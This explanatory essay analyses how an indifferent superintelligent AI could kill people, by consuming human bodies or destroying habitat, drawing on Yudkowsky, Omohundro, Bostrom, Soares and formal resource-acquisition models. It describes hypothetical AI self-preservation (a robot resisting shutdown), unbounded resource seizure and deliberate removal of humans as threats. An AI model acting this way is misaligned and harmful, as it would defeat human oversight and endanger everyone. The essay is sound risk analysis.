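# Human bodies as raw material and habitat destruction: two ways an indifferent AI could kill people

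## The remark about atoms and the ways people could die

Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a system much more capable than humans could kill everyone without any ill will. It would pursue a goal unrelated to people, and people would die as a result of what it did to get the land, energy and materials it needed. Critics often reply that human bodies are a tiny share of the matter within the system's reach, so it would have little reason to use them. Defenders answer that the bodies hardly matter, because industry on a large enough scale would use up or ruin the places where people live. Using bodies as raw material and destroying human habitat are different ways people could die, and the arguments for them rest on different facts, so an objection to one may not apply to the other.

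Much of the argument is about one sentence in Eliezer Yudkowsky's book chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008). Yudkowsky, an AI theorist then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

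### What the remark was meant to show

Yudkowsky was criticizing people's habit of predicting what non-human things will do by imagining themselves in the same position, as they do with other people. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) cites old science-fiction covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress, as if an insect-like alien would share the illustrator's tastes. The draft also describes an experiment in which the psychologists Barrett and Keil told people stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth. The subjects' answers to questions about the stories showed that they still pictured Uncomp in strongly human terms, though less so than another group pictured God.

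The remark about atoms illustrates that an AI could kill people without malice, just as a builder who fills in a pond has nothing against the frogs. Someone with this habit can miss that danger because they look for a motive, such as hatred or resentment at having to serve, and the danger seems to go away if neither is likely. The people who make the AI need no malice either. Yudkowsky points out that hardly anyone would destroy the world on purpose, so the case to worry about is somebody pressing a button with a false belief about what it does.

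In the chapter, the sentence about atoms ends a story about speed, which Yudkowsky presents as imagined rather than as a forecast. An AI learns to predict how proteins fold, has its own molecular machines about a week later, and can then rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. Such a rearrangement kills people unless the AI chooses it with living things in mind. The matter includes human bodies, along with the soil and the oceans.

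Without the rest of that paragraph, the sentence seems to be about bodies alone. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), replying to Yudkowsky on a blog, quotes a later version that goes further in this direction. In it, a paperclip-making AI has a use for your atoms, so leaving you alive has an opportunity cost, the value of whatever the AI could have made from you instead. This claim is stronger than the 2008 one, which was only that the AI could use your atoms, and people can put numbers to the loss.

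### Why a harmless goal would need so much

The remark assumes that an AI with some ordinary-sounding goal would seek large amounts of matter. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave an influential argument for this at a conference in March 2008. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, asks the audience to imagine a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It couldn't play if it were switched off, so it would resist being switched off. More computing power would improve its play, so it would try to get more, by stealing it if that worked. Omohundro argues that a system with almost any goal does better with more space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), and nothing in the goal itself gives it a reason to care who gets hurt.

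In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) split the argument into two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent system might aim only to count the grains of sand on a beach. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate aims, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, because these aims help with a wide range of final goals.

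Even an agent with a small goal could keep finding uses for resources. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check the count again and again, as long as it had no better use for those resources. But he adds that an agent without easy ways to gather resources, or to turn them into something useful, may find that getting more is not worth the effort. The thesis therefore predicts a general tendency to acquire resources, but leaves open whether any particular thing, such as a human body, is worth the trouble.

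### Paperclips and the Riemann hypothesis

Bostrom had already given the argument's best-known illustration in his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In it, a well-meaning team of programmers make a mistake and produce a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. The superintelligence turns all of the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into "paperclip manufacturing facilities".

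Later writers tell the story differently. In the version Caplan quotes, the AI makes clips out of people. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), it turns as much matter as possible into clips. In the reference entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), it destroys people as a side effect of consuming resources they need to survive. Others added the detail of whether people are made into clips. Bostrom's original wording is about factories, which could starve people just by taking up farmland.

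A similar story is attributed, second-hand, to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. A machine sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, and consumes the Earth to build computers for the search. Benson-Tilsen and Soares take the attribution from a textbook by Russell and Norvig. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the Alignment Forum website, names Minsky only as a possible origin, and in its version the machine converts the whole solar system.

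The story dates from a time when the hypothesis was the obvious example of a problem nobody could solve, but it has since been proved without harm to the Earth. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he discovered while working with the company's model Claude. It fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematical arguments. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that by the next day independent mathematicians had confirmed every step with several checking programs.

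That does not refute Minsky, because his story does not depend on how much computing the proof takes. It concerns a system that has the proof as its only goal, can get more hardware, and has nothing to weigh against doing so. Alpöge's project was a bounded task with a person in charge. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, starting in a simpler setting and then moving to another where two ideas might combine, and Claude supplied a key suggestion towards the end. The checking was also bounded, because the mathematicians ran their programs, got their answer and announced it, whereas Bostrom's paperclip counter would have gone on verifying. Testing the claim about open-ended goals would require building a system with such a goal and the freedom to gather resources for it, which is what Minsky's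 story warns against.

The story is vivid partly because it assumes that anything clever enough to settle the Riemann hypothesis would also pursue a single goal without limit. The proof is slight evidence against that assumption, because Claude helped to produce it under a mathematician's direction.

### Bodies, surroundings and threats

The remark about atoms and the two thought experiments do not specify how people would physically die. One possibility is the raw-material route, in which people die because an AI uses the matter or energy in their bodies, such as carbon, water or chemical energy.

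The AI could also take what people live on. It might cover farmland with solar panels and machine halls, or burn crops and forests as fuel. Or it could ruin surroundings it has no use for, by heating the air beyond what a body can stand or letting poisons escape from its factories. Both belong to the habitat route, in which the AI has no interest in people's bodies but kills them as a side effect of taking or ruining what they depend on.

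An AI could destroy human habitat by taking it or by spoiling it. A field is useful to the AI, so one can ask whether it is worth the effort of seizing, just as one can ask that about a body. Heat and poison are by-products of work the AI does for other reasons, and it could make the air over a city deadly without having any use for that air. An argument that some resource is too small to be worth taking may therefore be a reason to expect the AI to spare bodies, and perhaps even fields, but it is not a reason to expect people to survive the exhaust.

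One AI could do several of these things at once. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, describes a number of them in *But why would the AI kill us?*, which opens by quoting the remark about atoms. Soares notes that living things hold a great deal of energy and that an AI could burn them as fuel. This would use people as raw material and destroy the crops in their habitat. Soares also imagines an AI that encloses the Sun to collect its light, so that the Earth freezes, and writes that "It doesn't need to consume your personal biomass to kill you". This is the plainest example of killing people by destroying their habitat.

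Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention an AI with the goal of curing cancer, which might harm the living world by spreading robotic laboratories, or might kidnap people as test subjects. The laboratories would kill people through habitat destruction. The kidnapping doesn't quite fit the raw-material route, because the AI would use people for how their bodies work rather than for what their bodies contain.

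A third possibility is deliberate removal, in which the AI kills people because they are a threat or an obstacle. Like the other two, it doesn't require hatred. Omohundro's chess robot already has a reason to act against anyone who tries to turn it off, and Soares argues that a humanity able to build one superintelligence could build a second, which might become a rival to the first. Removal differs in that the deaths serve a purpose. An AI that destroyed people's habitat would gain nothing from their deaths and lose nothing if everyone somehow survived. Bostrom mentions both removal and raw material in a footnote to the 2012 paper: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." The footnote doesn't mention habitat destruction, though an AI that acquired resources without limit, as Bostrom expects, would be unlikely to spare farmland.

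### An optimizer to which people count for nothing

The comparison between the raw-material and habitat routes concerns a particular kind of AI, an indifferent optimizer: a capable system that pursues a goal in which the state of people counts for nothing, either way. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give a precise version of the idea. Divide the universe into regions, and let the value that the system assigns to the whole be the sum of the values it assigns to the parts:

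$$U(s) = \sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the state of region $i$. The system is indifferent to a region when $U_i$ is constant, so that every state the region could be in has the same value. A thriving city, an empty plain and a field of computers would all score the same. Whatever the system does in that region, it does to gain resources it can use elsewhere, and the two authors argue that, within their model, it will usually have a reason to act there.

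Under this definition, a hateful system is not indifferent, since it would give the region a higher score with the people dead. A system with even a faint preference for keeping people alive is not indifferent either. Whether real AIs would have such a preference is much disputed. Soares limits the essay to an AI that is "truly indifferent" and treats whether AIs will care about people as a separate argument.

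Indifference is also different from ignorance. A system might predict people's behaviour extremely well and still have a goal that doesn't include them. But the purest case is a system that knows nothing about people at all. It cannot see them as rivals and deliberately remove them, nor can it take care to avoid them or bargain with them. It takes matter, energy and ground wherever that helps its goal, so whether people live depends only on what they are made of and where they are. The quantities that matter are how much the system can gain from their bodies and how much damage the rest of its work does around them.

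A real AI is unlikely to be this ignorant of people. Developers train current models on enormous amounts of human writing, and even the AI in Yudkowsky's one-week story may have to pay for courier deliveries, which requires some idea of whom to pay. An AI powerful enough to be dangerous would almost certainly know that people exist, so it could also decide to remove them, bargain with them or spare them. The ignorant optimizer is still useful, like a frictionless surface in physics, because it shows the effect of one cause without the others.

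Soares would say that it matters little which route carries the danger, because the conclusion is "overdetermined". An indifferent AI has several reasons to do things that kill everyone, each sufficient on its own, so ruling one out does not change the conclusion. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), he gave the basic argument without mentioning atoms: AIs that do not care about people use the world's resources for their own ends, and "we die as a side effect".

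That reply works only if the remaining reasons are strong enough on their own. The two routes also differ in the technology they require and in what an AI would give up by avoiding them. To gain from human bodies, an AI would need machinery that can turn flesh into something useful to it. A factory can poison a river just by dumping its waste, so habitat destruction could begin with much cruder technology and perhaps much sooner. An AI would give up a small amount of matter by leaving bodies alone, but keeping the Earth habitable might require it to grow more slowly or keep industry off the whole planet. The more it would have to give up, the more it would have to care about people to let them live.

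## The objection that human bodies are too small a share to matter

Some critics say that an AI would have little use for people because human bodies contain too little matter and energy to be worth taking. Others say the same of the whole Earth. People often confuse these claims because both are about small shares, but an AI that ignored human bodies could still take the farmland people depend on. It might leave the farmland too if the whole Earth were negligible.

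### Critics who expect AIs to leave for space

The best-known critics apply this objection to the Earth rather than to human bodies. The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, wrote that people and AIs have no reason to fight because they suit different places. People can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while machines can expand into the whole universe. Tipler expects AIs to "leave the Earth, and never look back", and compares them to the early humans who left the East African Rift Valley.

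The comparison doesn't help Tipler much. The valley runs through Ethiopia and Kenya, which together have more than 150 million people. Some early humans left, but others stayed and kept using the land. AIs could likewise spread into space and keep growing on Earth. Tipler also thinks AIs might take the Moon or Mars apart, and he doesn't explain why they would spare the Earth, which is bigger and closer. He is also optimistic because he believes AIs will start out with the non-violent attitude of science, but an indifferent optimizer might not have that attitude.

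The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, relies more on physics. In his 2017 Scientific American essay *Falling Walls*, he writes that space is hostile to people but friendly to well-designed robots, and has many more resources than "our thin film of biosphere", which gets less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He expects self-replicating factories to start in the asteroid belt and beyond, transform the solar system, and fill the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. In a talk transcribed in organism.earth's *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, he says AIs will go to outer space because almost all the matter and energy is there. Axios' *Computers to be smarter than man by 2050 says AI expert* (2017) quotes his remark to the Guardian that AIs will see "little point in getting stuck to our bit of the biosphere".

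Current engineering gives this view some support. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), a paper by Google researchers, proposes data centres on solar-powered satellites. A panel in a suitable orbit collects up to eight times as much energy in a year as one on the ground at middle latitudes, and the satellites would put less strain on land and water. So even an AI indifferent to people could have good reasons to move to space.

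But Schmidhuber expects most AIs, not all, to lose interest in the Earth. He thinks some will stay fascinated with life until they fully understand it. He also predicts an enormous variety of AIs with partly conflicting goals, all competing to survive. If most of them ignore the Earth, the rest have an opportunity to use its resources.

A blunter version of the claim circulates among effective accelerationists, or e/accs, who want to speed up AI development. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) describes it as the view that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is big. According to Yudkowsky, the post he was answering rejected any hope of making an AI care about people and relied on size alone, so this version applies most directly to an indifferent optimizer. This is an opponent's summary, and accelerationists might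 word the view more carefully.

The programmer George Hotz took a middle position when he debated Yudkowsky in August 2023, arguing that AIs might eventually take people's atoms, but only after they had used up easier targets. *Summary of ending argument with a bit of editorializing*, a set of notes on the debate, gives his estimate of the wait as about 1,000 years. Writing the next day as geohot (2023), in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he said the crux was a different question, whether AIs will look more like formal systems or like "inscrutable weight matrices".

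### How much bodies, living things and the Sun contain

People, including children, weigh about 50 kilograms on average, so eight billion of them weigh about $4 \times 10^{11}$ kilograms, or roughly 7 parts in 100 trillion of the Earth's mass. Living matter is a closer comparison because its chemistry is similar to that of human bodies. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that all living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. People account for 0.06 billion tonnes of it, or about one part in 9,000.

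Body tissue stores roughly 12 million joules per kilogram, averaged over fat, protein and water, or about $5 \times 10^{18}$ joules for all of humanity. A person uses about 100 watts, so humanity uses about 800 billion watts, and at that rate the stored energy would last ten weeks. That is close to the longest that people survive without food, so the estimate is about right.

Yudkowsky gives the Earth's share of the Sun's output as $4.54 \times 10^{-10}$, and the Google proposal gives the whole output as $3.86 \times 10^{26}$ watts, so the Earth receives $1.75 \times 10^{17}$ watts of sunlight. In about half a minute, that sunlight delivers as much energy as all human bodies contain. The dry matter of all living things weighs about twice as much as its carbon and stores around 20 million joules per kilogram, so sunlight takes a day and a half to deliver as much energy as all of it contains.

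| | Mass | Energy | Human bodies by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human bodies | $4 \times 10^{11}$ kg | $5 \times 10^{18}$ J stored | |
| All living things (dry) | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ kg | $2.2 \times 10^{22}$ J stored | about 1 part in 9,000 of the carbon |
| Asteroid belt | $2.4 \times 10^{21}$ kg | | $1.7 \times 10^{-10}$ of the mass |
| Earth's crust | $2.7 \times 10^{22}$ kg | | $1.5 \times 10^{-11}$ of the mass |
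| Whole Earth | $6.0 \times 10^{24}$ kg | receives $1.75 \times 10^{17}$ W of sunlight | $7 \times 10^{-14}$ of the mass; 29 seconds of the sunlight |
| Sun | $2.0 \times 10^{30}$ kg | emits $3.86 \times 10^{26}$ W | $2 \times 10^{-19}$ of the mass; 13 billionths of a second of the output |

An AI that has only just started would capture very little sunlight. Suppose it uses energy at the rate the world does now, about $6 \times 10^{20}$ joules a year. Human bodies would then supply it for three days, and the living world, mostly plants, for more than thirty years. Burning forests and crops for fuel is therefore a more serious possibility early on than the comparison with sunlight suggests, though human bodies are a trivial source of energy by either measure.

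### Bodies contain little that is scarce

Some people who dislike the remark about atoms are worried about AI themselves. In online discussions, they point out that most atoms are much easier to get than the ones in people, who can run away or defend themselves. In the forum thread *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a commenter asks whether our atoms are "really that valuable" once the AI accounts for people fighting back. If they aren't, the net yield could be negative, meaning the AI would use more resources to take the atoms than they are worth to it.

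These critics also worry about credibility. Someone new to the subject will probably test the argument on whichever part is easiest to check. If that part is the claim about atoms, and it seems weak, they may dismiss the rest, even though the rest doesn't depend on it.

Chemistry supports this objection. By weight, a human body is about 65 percent oxygen, 18 percent carbon and 10 percent hydrogen, and most of the rest is nitrogen, calcium and phosphorus. Oxygen makes up nearly half of the Earth's crust, nitrogen makes up most of the air, and the oceans contain an enormous amount of hydrogen. Carbon is less plentiful, but the air alone holds about 15,000 times as much as people do. Burning fossil fuels adds as much carbon to the air every two days as all human bodies contain, and an AI that wanted carbon could collect it from those emissions.

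In BCG's interview *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber says that people don't kill ants just for being less clever, and that all the ants on the planet still weigh about as much as all the people. Nobody has tried to harvest them, which is what one would expect if small, scattered bodies are a poor source of material. But builders often destroy anthills without wanting anything from the ants.

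The remark about atoms is more plausible if everything happens very fast. The molecular machines in Yudkowsky's one-week story might convert whatever they touched, and separating out the people would then take extra work. The small share of matter in bodies would give people little protection, because the AI would never decide whether bodies in particular were worth collecting. One of the online critics partly withdrew the objection when somebody raised this case, but still thought people were more likely to be killed as a threat or to die from losing what they live on.

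At slower speeds the critics are probably right that an AI would have little interest in bodies, but it could still kill people by destroying their habitat. An AI that wants energy has far more reason to take cropland than bodies. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person, and sunlight there averages about 190 watts per square metre. At that rate, each person's share receives as much energy in half an hour as their body stores.

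A reader can accept that human bodies are too small a share to matter and still expect people to die. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* calls the energy an AI could get by harvesting the living world "a rounding error", but finds it much more plausible that the by-products of rapid industrialization would wreck the climate.

### A small Earth is not necessarily a safe one

If the whole Earth were too small a share to matter, people's habitat would be safe too. How small the Earth's share is depends on what an AI is short of. If it wants sunlight, the Earth's share is under half a billionth. If it wants matter of any kind, the Earth has about 0.2 percent of the mass of the planets, and Jupiter has most of the rest. But Jupiter is mainly hydrogen and helium, and lifting a kilogram out of its gravity takes about 28 times as much energy as lifting one out of the Earth's.

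If an AI wants rock and metal, however, the planet it starts on is one of the largest deposits in the solar system. The Earth has about half of the combined mass of the four rocky planets. The asteroid belt, where Schmidhuber expects some of the first factories, has 6 billion times the mass of all human bodies but only about 1/2,500 of the Earth's mass. The notes on the Hotz debate give the mass of the other usable bodies in the solar system as $1.44 \times 10^{24}$ kilograms, which is a quarter of the Earth's mass and must leave out Venus.

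Hotz's 1,000 years also looks too long. Everything people have built so far weighs roughly $10^{15}$ kilograms. Industry that began at that size would have to double about thirty times to use up the $1.44 \times 10^{24}$ kilograms in the notes. Thirty doublings in 1,000 years means one every 33 years, slower than the world economy grows today. If the doubling time were one year, the wait would be thirty years. More efficient replicators would also shorten the wait, according to the notes. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) concludes that growth at any steady rate would exhaust the solar system's energy fairly soon too. A solar system ten times as large would allow only three or four more doublings.

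This arithmetic isn't enough to support the objection, which also assumes that AIs leave negligible things alone. People often do. For example, they walk past a coin on the pavement because they would rather spend their time and attention on something else. An AI that can build more machines to do its collecting is not short of attention in the same way.

A commenter in the forum thread offers a better example, national parks. The commenter suggests that the Earth's share of planetary mass is probably about the same as the parks' share of the world's land, or smaller, and that people leave the parks alone. But people do so because enough of them like having parks to pass laws against mining and building there. An indifferent AI would have no such desire to keep the Earth.

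This is the core of Yudkowsky's reply to the accelerationists. A large solar system makes it cheap to spare the Earth but gives an AI no reason to do it. If an AI did care about people, the solar system would hardly need to be large, since 800 billion watts is about one part in 220,000 of the sunlight reaching the Earth. (Growing food wastes most of the light that falls on it, so feeding everyone from ordinary farms takes far more than that.)

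Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer Tipler by name. In their model, whether an agent leaves a region alone depends on whether it values the region's state for its own sake and whether it can act there without a permanent loss of resources, not on the region's size. Their example is a solar panel, which takes energy to make and later returns that energy. An agent indifferent to a region never does worse by taking resources there without a permanent loss, provided the resources it uses at the start aren't needed elsewhere. If exploiting a region would use more resources than it returned, this result doesn't apply, and an indifferent agent could have a reason to stay away.

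## The reply that anything worth more than it costs will be taken

People who defend the remark about atoms mostly accept that human bodies are a tiny share of what an AI could use, but they think the size of the share doesn't matter. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares imagines a reader who asks why an AI wouldn't leave people alone and mine asteroids, since there is so little energy here compared with the rest of the universe. He replies that the AI doesn't have to choose between the Sun and the living world, because "it can just harvest both". On this view, an indifferent optimizer takes any resource that yields more energy than harvesting it uses.

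Soares also argues that the AI would have a reason to hurry. Getting energy early would let it think, design and build sooner. Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies keep passing beyond the reach of any probe, so an AI that launched its probes a little earlier could reach a few more of them.

He also suggests that the net yield from taking living things apart depends on skill. People haven't taken cows apart for spare parts, he writes, partly because they don't yet know how to assemble the parts into something more useful than a cow. An AI that was better at rearranging matter would get more value from the same body. This is a fair reply to estimates of a body's value that assume today's technology. But the same skill would also make rock, seawater and sunlight more valuable, so it remains unclear whether the AI would use bodies or these other resources first.

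### How much energy a square metre holds

To support the argument, Soares says from memory that burning the living matter on a square metre of land yields about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls there in a day. He warns that he hadn't done the calculation for years. The figure probably comes from his earlier paper with Benson-Tilsen, which borrows two numbers from *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, a study of self-copying machines by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2000). Freitas estimated that land carries about 10 kilograms of living matter per square metre, with $10^7$ joules of recoverable energy in each kilogram. That makes $10^8$ joules per square metre, compared with at most $10^7$ joules of sunlight in an eight-hour day.

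The ratio of ten is about right for land. According to the 2018 census by Bar-On and colleagues, living things on land contain about 470 billion tonnes of carbon, which works out at $1.3 \times 10^8$ joules per square metre. Sunlight on the ground averages about 190 watts per square metre, or $1.6 \times 10^7$ joules a day, so the living matter holds about eight days' worth. Ten is too high for the whole globe, because the oceans contain very little living matter for their size. The global figure is between one and a half and three days, depending on whether one counts the sunlight above the atmosphere or below it.

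Most of that energy is in forests. An average wheat field just before harvest holds only about as much energy as it receives from the sun in one day, so an AI that wanted the field would probably want it for the land rather than the wheat.

An AI could also collect this energy only once. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a square metre of forest holds so much energy because it has been storing sunlight for years, and another answered that the AI could burn the forest and then put solar panels on top. If a power station turns 35 percent of the heat into electricity and a panel turns 20 percent of the sunlight into electricity, burning what grew on the square metre gives as much electricity as the panel produces in two weeks. That's a small bonus, but the AI would have to clear the trees anyway before laying the panels, so collecting the fuel would take almost no extra effort. Soares's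 argument works well for trees. Human bodies add less than a three-thousandth to the energy on an average square metre of land, and whether they are worth collecting has to be calculated separately.

### A model of an agent that gathers resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares formalize the net-yield argument mathematically. They define a simplified universe and an agent that acts in it, then prove under what conditions the agent takes resources from a region it is indifferent to.

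Time runs in steps, and the universe has a fixed number of regions. At step $t$, region $i$ is in some state $s_i^t$. The agent chooses an action $a_i^t$ for that region, and the region changes according to its own rule:

$$s_i^{t+1} = T_i(a_i^t, s_i^t)$$

The agent also has a pool of resources, $R^t$. These can be energy or matter, but also machines and know-how. It assigns part of the pool, $R_i^t$, to each region, and what it can do in a region depends on what it has assigned there, since it can't mine without a drill. Every action then returns some resources, perhaps fewer than the agent put in and perhaps more. The next pool consists of whatever the regions return, plus whatever the agent held back:

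$$R^{t+1} = \Big(R^t \setminus \bigcup_i R_i^t\Big) \cup \bigcup_i T_i^R(R_i^t, a_i^t, s_i^t)$$

The agent scores each plan by adding up the values of the regions' final states, as in the definition of indifference, and always follows a plan with the largest sum.

The proofs rely on what the two authors call a cheap lunch, a series of actions in one region that always returns at least what the agent put in and at some point returns something extra. The solar panel that returns the energy invested in it is an example. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's other plans if it uses only resources that those plans leave idle.

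If there is a compatible cheap lunch in region $i$, an agent indifferent to that region can add it to any plan that gains nothing from the region and do exactly as well as before. This lemma underlies the reply to Tipler. The proof is that adding the lunch never leaves the pool smaller than it would have been, so every step of the original plan is still possible, and nothing that happens in region $i$ changes the total.

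It follows that if the original plan was the best available, the combined plan is equally good, so at least one of the best plans takes resources from region $i$. This theorem still allows the agent to do just as well without taking them. Another theorem shows that if resources from region $i$ would let the agent achieve something elsewhere that it couldn't achieve without them, every best plan takes something from region $i$. This result extends to an agent that does care about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the difference in value between the best and worst states the region could be in.

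Their worked example is called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of $m$ cells, and each cell contains a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and leaves a permanent X in that cell. It can also use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it weights each region by how much it cares about the 1s there.

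People live in region $h$, and the agent gives that region a weight of zero. If the other regions start with at least $m$ zeros between them, every best plan burns all the cells in region $h$, or all but one. If a plan leaves two cells there unburnt while a 0 remains elsewhere, the agent could do better by burning one of the two and using the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remains elsewhere, the agent must have burnt some of the cells it cares about to get enough energy, and it would have done better to burn the ones in region $h$.

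An agent that gives region $h$ a positive weight also interferes with it. The agent fills the region with 1s and burns most of what it can't use. The people who live there are unlikely to want the region filled with 1s.

### What the theorems leave out

Every cell the agent burns in the Bit Universe gives it a full unit of energy, with none used up in collecting it, so the net yield is positive by assumption. MIRI acknowledged in *New paper*, its 2015 announcement of the work, that the net yield may not be positive on the real Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it would be positive for the living world, based on the energy in living matter per square metre. Nearly all of that energy is in plants, so it is good evidence that an AI would harvest forests but much weaker evidence that it would harvest people.

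The theorems also don't establish how much the agent takes. They show only that it does something profitable in the region, and a single solar panel in a desert would meet that condition.

The model's biggest limit for comparing the two routes is its rule for how regions change. The next state of region $i$ depends only on its current state and on what the agent does there. A factory in one region therefore cannot warm the next one, poison its river or darken its sky. Regions affect each other only through the agent's pool of resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that this independence is "not entirely realistic", since physics has no such borders. They adopted it so that they could describe an agent that wants nothing from a region for its own sake.

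As a result, the model can represent an AI stripping the region where people live, but not one damaging that region from a neighboring one. Treating the whole Earth as a single region would put the factory and the people in the same region, but the theorems would then predict only that the agent does something profitable somewhere on Earth. Whether people survived would depend on physical details that the model doesn't contain. A reader who relied on the model alone would think an AI had to want something in people's region before it could harm them.

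Some readers thought the proofs established more than they can. A commenter on *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'*, an informal guide to the paper, objected to the statement that the paper had proved that agents converge on gathering resources. The commenter wrote that this is a claim about the world, and that one can prove only that it holds in a toy model. How sensitive the result is to changes in the model, and how closely the model resembles reality, are further questions. The commenter still expected the result to hold in many other toy models and to be relevant to the real world.

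In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) finds the result about indifferent agents plausible but unsurprising. He remarks that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. But he objects that the wider argument for danger from AI is meant to cover many kinds of agents, including ones that care about people. For those agents, he thinks the model shows only that they will sometimes move resources from one region to another, as nearly everyone does, and not that they would move enough to ruin anybody. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other things.

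He adds that the weights in the Bit Universe come from outside, presumably from the agent's designers, who could give people's region a large weight so that resources flow towards people. But a large weight only makes 1s in region $h$ count for more in the agent's goal, whatever the inhabitants want, so the agent may still not care about those people.

Thorstad also proposes some simple repairs. Designers could have the agent estimate how likely people are to find an action morally acceptable, and rate the action lower the less likely that is. Such an agent would no longer be an indifferent optimizer. Designers could instead cap how much value the agent can get from any outcome, which might leave it indifferent to people but with less reason to acquire every available resource. His criticism is mainly a reason to doubt that AIs will be indifferent, and it only slightly weakens the claim about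 what an indifferent AI would do.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney examines how much of the general idea holds without special assumptions about regions. He treats an agent's future as a tree, in which the agent chooses some branches and chance decides others. The agent has more power on a branch if it can bring about a wider range of results from there. If one branch allows everything another allows and extends the range in every direction, an agent that maximizes expected value will choose it, as long as the agent has any preferences at all. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money and energy could have roughly this effect, and concludes that there is some truth in the claim that agents tend to seek power.

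But he points out that nearly every real choice removes some options, and then it may be impossible to say which branch gives more power. Take a version of his example with ten possible outcomes. On one branch the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. On the other it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that is happy with nine of the ten outcomes prefers the first branch, where it can rule out the bad one and be certain to succeed, instead of having an 11 in 12 chance. An agent that wants only one of the ten prefers the second branch, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance instead of 1 in 9.

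Collecting human bodies is a choice of this kind, because it yields some energy but uses machines that could do other work and risks a fight. An AI that always wants more might do it and one that is easily satisfied might not, but nobody can say which it would be without knowing its goal. Tarsney thinks an agent's behavior can be predicted more confidently if it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. That fits Soares's picture of a superintelligence for which resistance is a minor problem.

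### Machines that eat living matter

An AI would not need vans, harvesters or power stations if it had machines small enough to feed on living matter in place. This is the physical case that best suits the raw-material route. K. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, warned in 1986 that tiny self-copying machines could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days, a scenario that came to be called gray goo. Freitas prefers the term ecophagy, or eating the environment, and in his paper he tries to calculate how fast it could happen.

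He explains why such machines would consume living matter. The designs he considers are made largely of diamond-like carbon, and carbon makes up about 23 percent of living matter by weight but only 0.03 percent of the Earth's crust. Living matter can also be burned for energy, while ordinary rock contains almost no energy that a small machine could use. A swarm of carbon machines would therefore use plants and animals as both raw material and fuel.

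The advantage depends on what the machines are made of. The crust is about 8 percent aluminium and a human body contains practically none, so aluminium machines would have no reason to use people as material. Bodies are an imperfect source even for carbon machines. Some designs need up to 41 times as much sulphur as living matter supplies, and gathering the rest would slow them down. Coal is a better source in some ways, since it lies in thick seams and, like living matter, can be burned for energy. By Freitas's figures, coal deposits contain roughly 200,000 times as much carbon as all human bodies do.

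As for speed, Freitas starts with the simplest machine he can imagine, with about 70 million atoms, and supposes that it copies itself in about 100 seconds. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes. The total mass of the swarm then grows as

$$M(t) = M_0\, e^{t/\tau}$$

where $M_0$ is the mass of one machine and $\tau$ is the copying time. The swarm would have to grow by a factor of about $7 \times 10^{32}$ to use all the carbon in living things. That takes 76 copying times, or a little over two hours. Drifting on the wind from one starting point, the machines would need about a month to cover the globe, but if somebody released them at a million evenly spaced places they could do it in 40 minutes.

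Heat is a tighter limit. The machines give off heat as they work, and the Earth can get rid of it only by radiating it to space, which it does faster when it is hotter. Freitas calculates the shortest time in which the swarm could double for the last time without pushing the surface above a temperature $T$:

$$t = \frac{E}{4\pi R^2 \epsilon \sigma T^4 - P}$$

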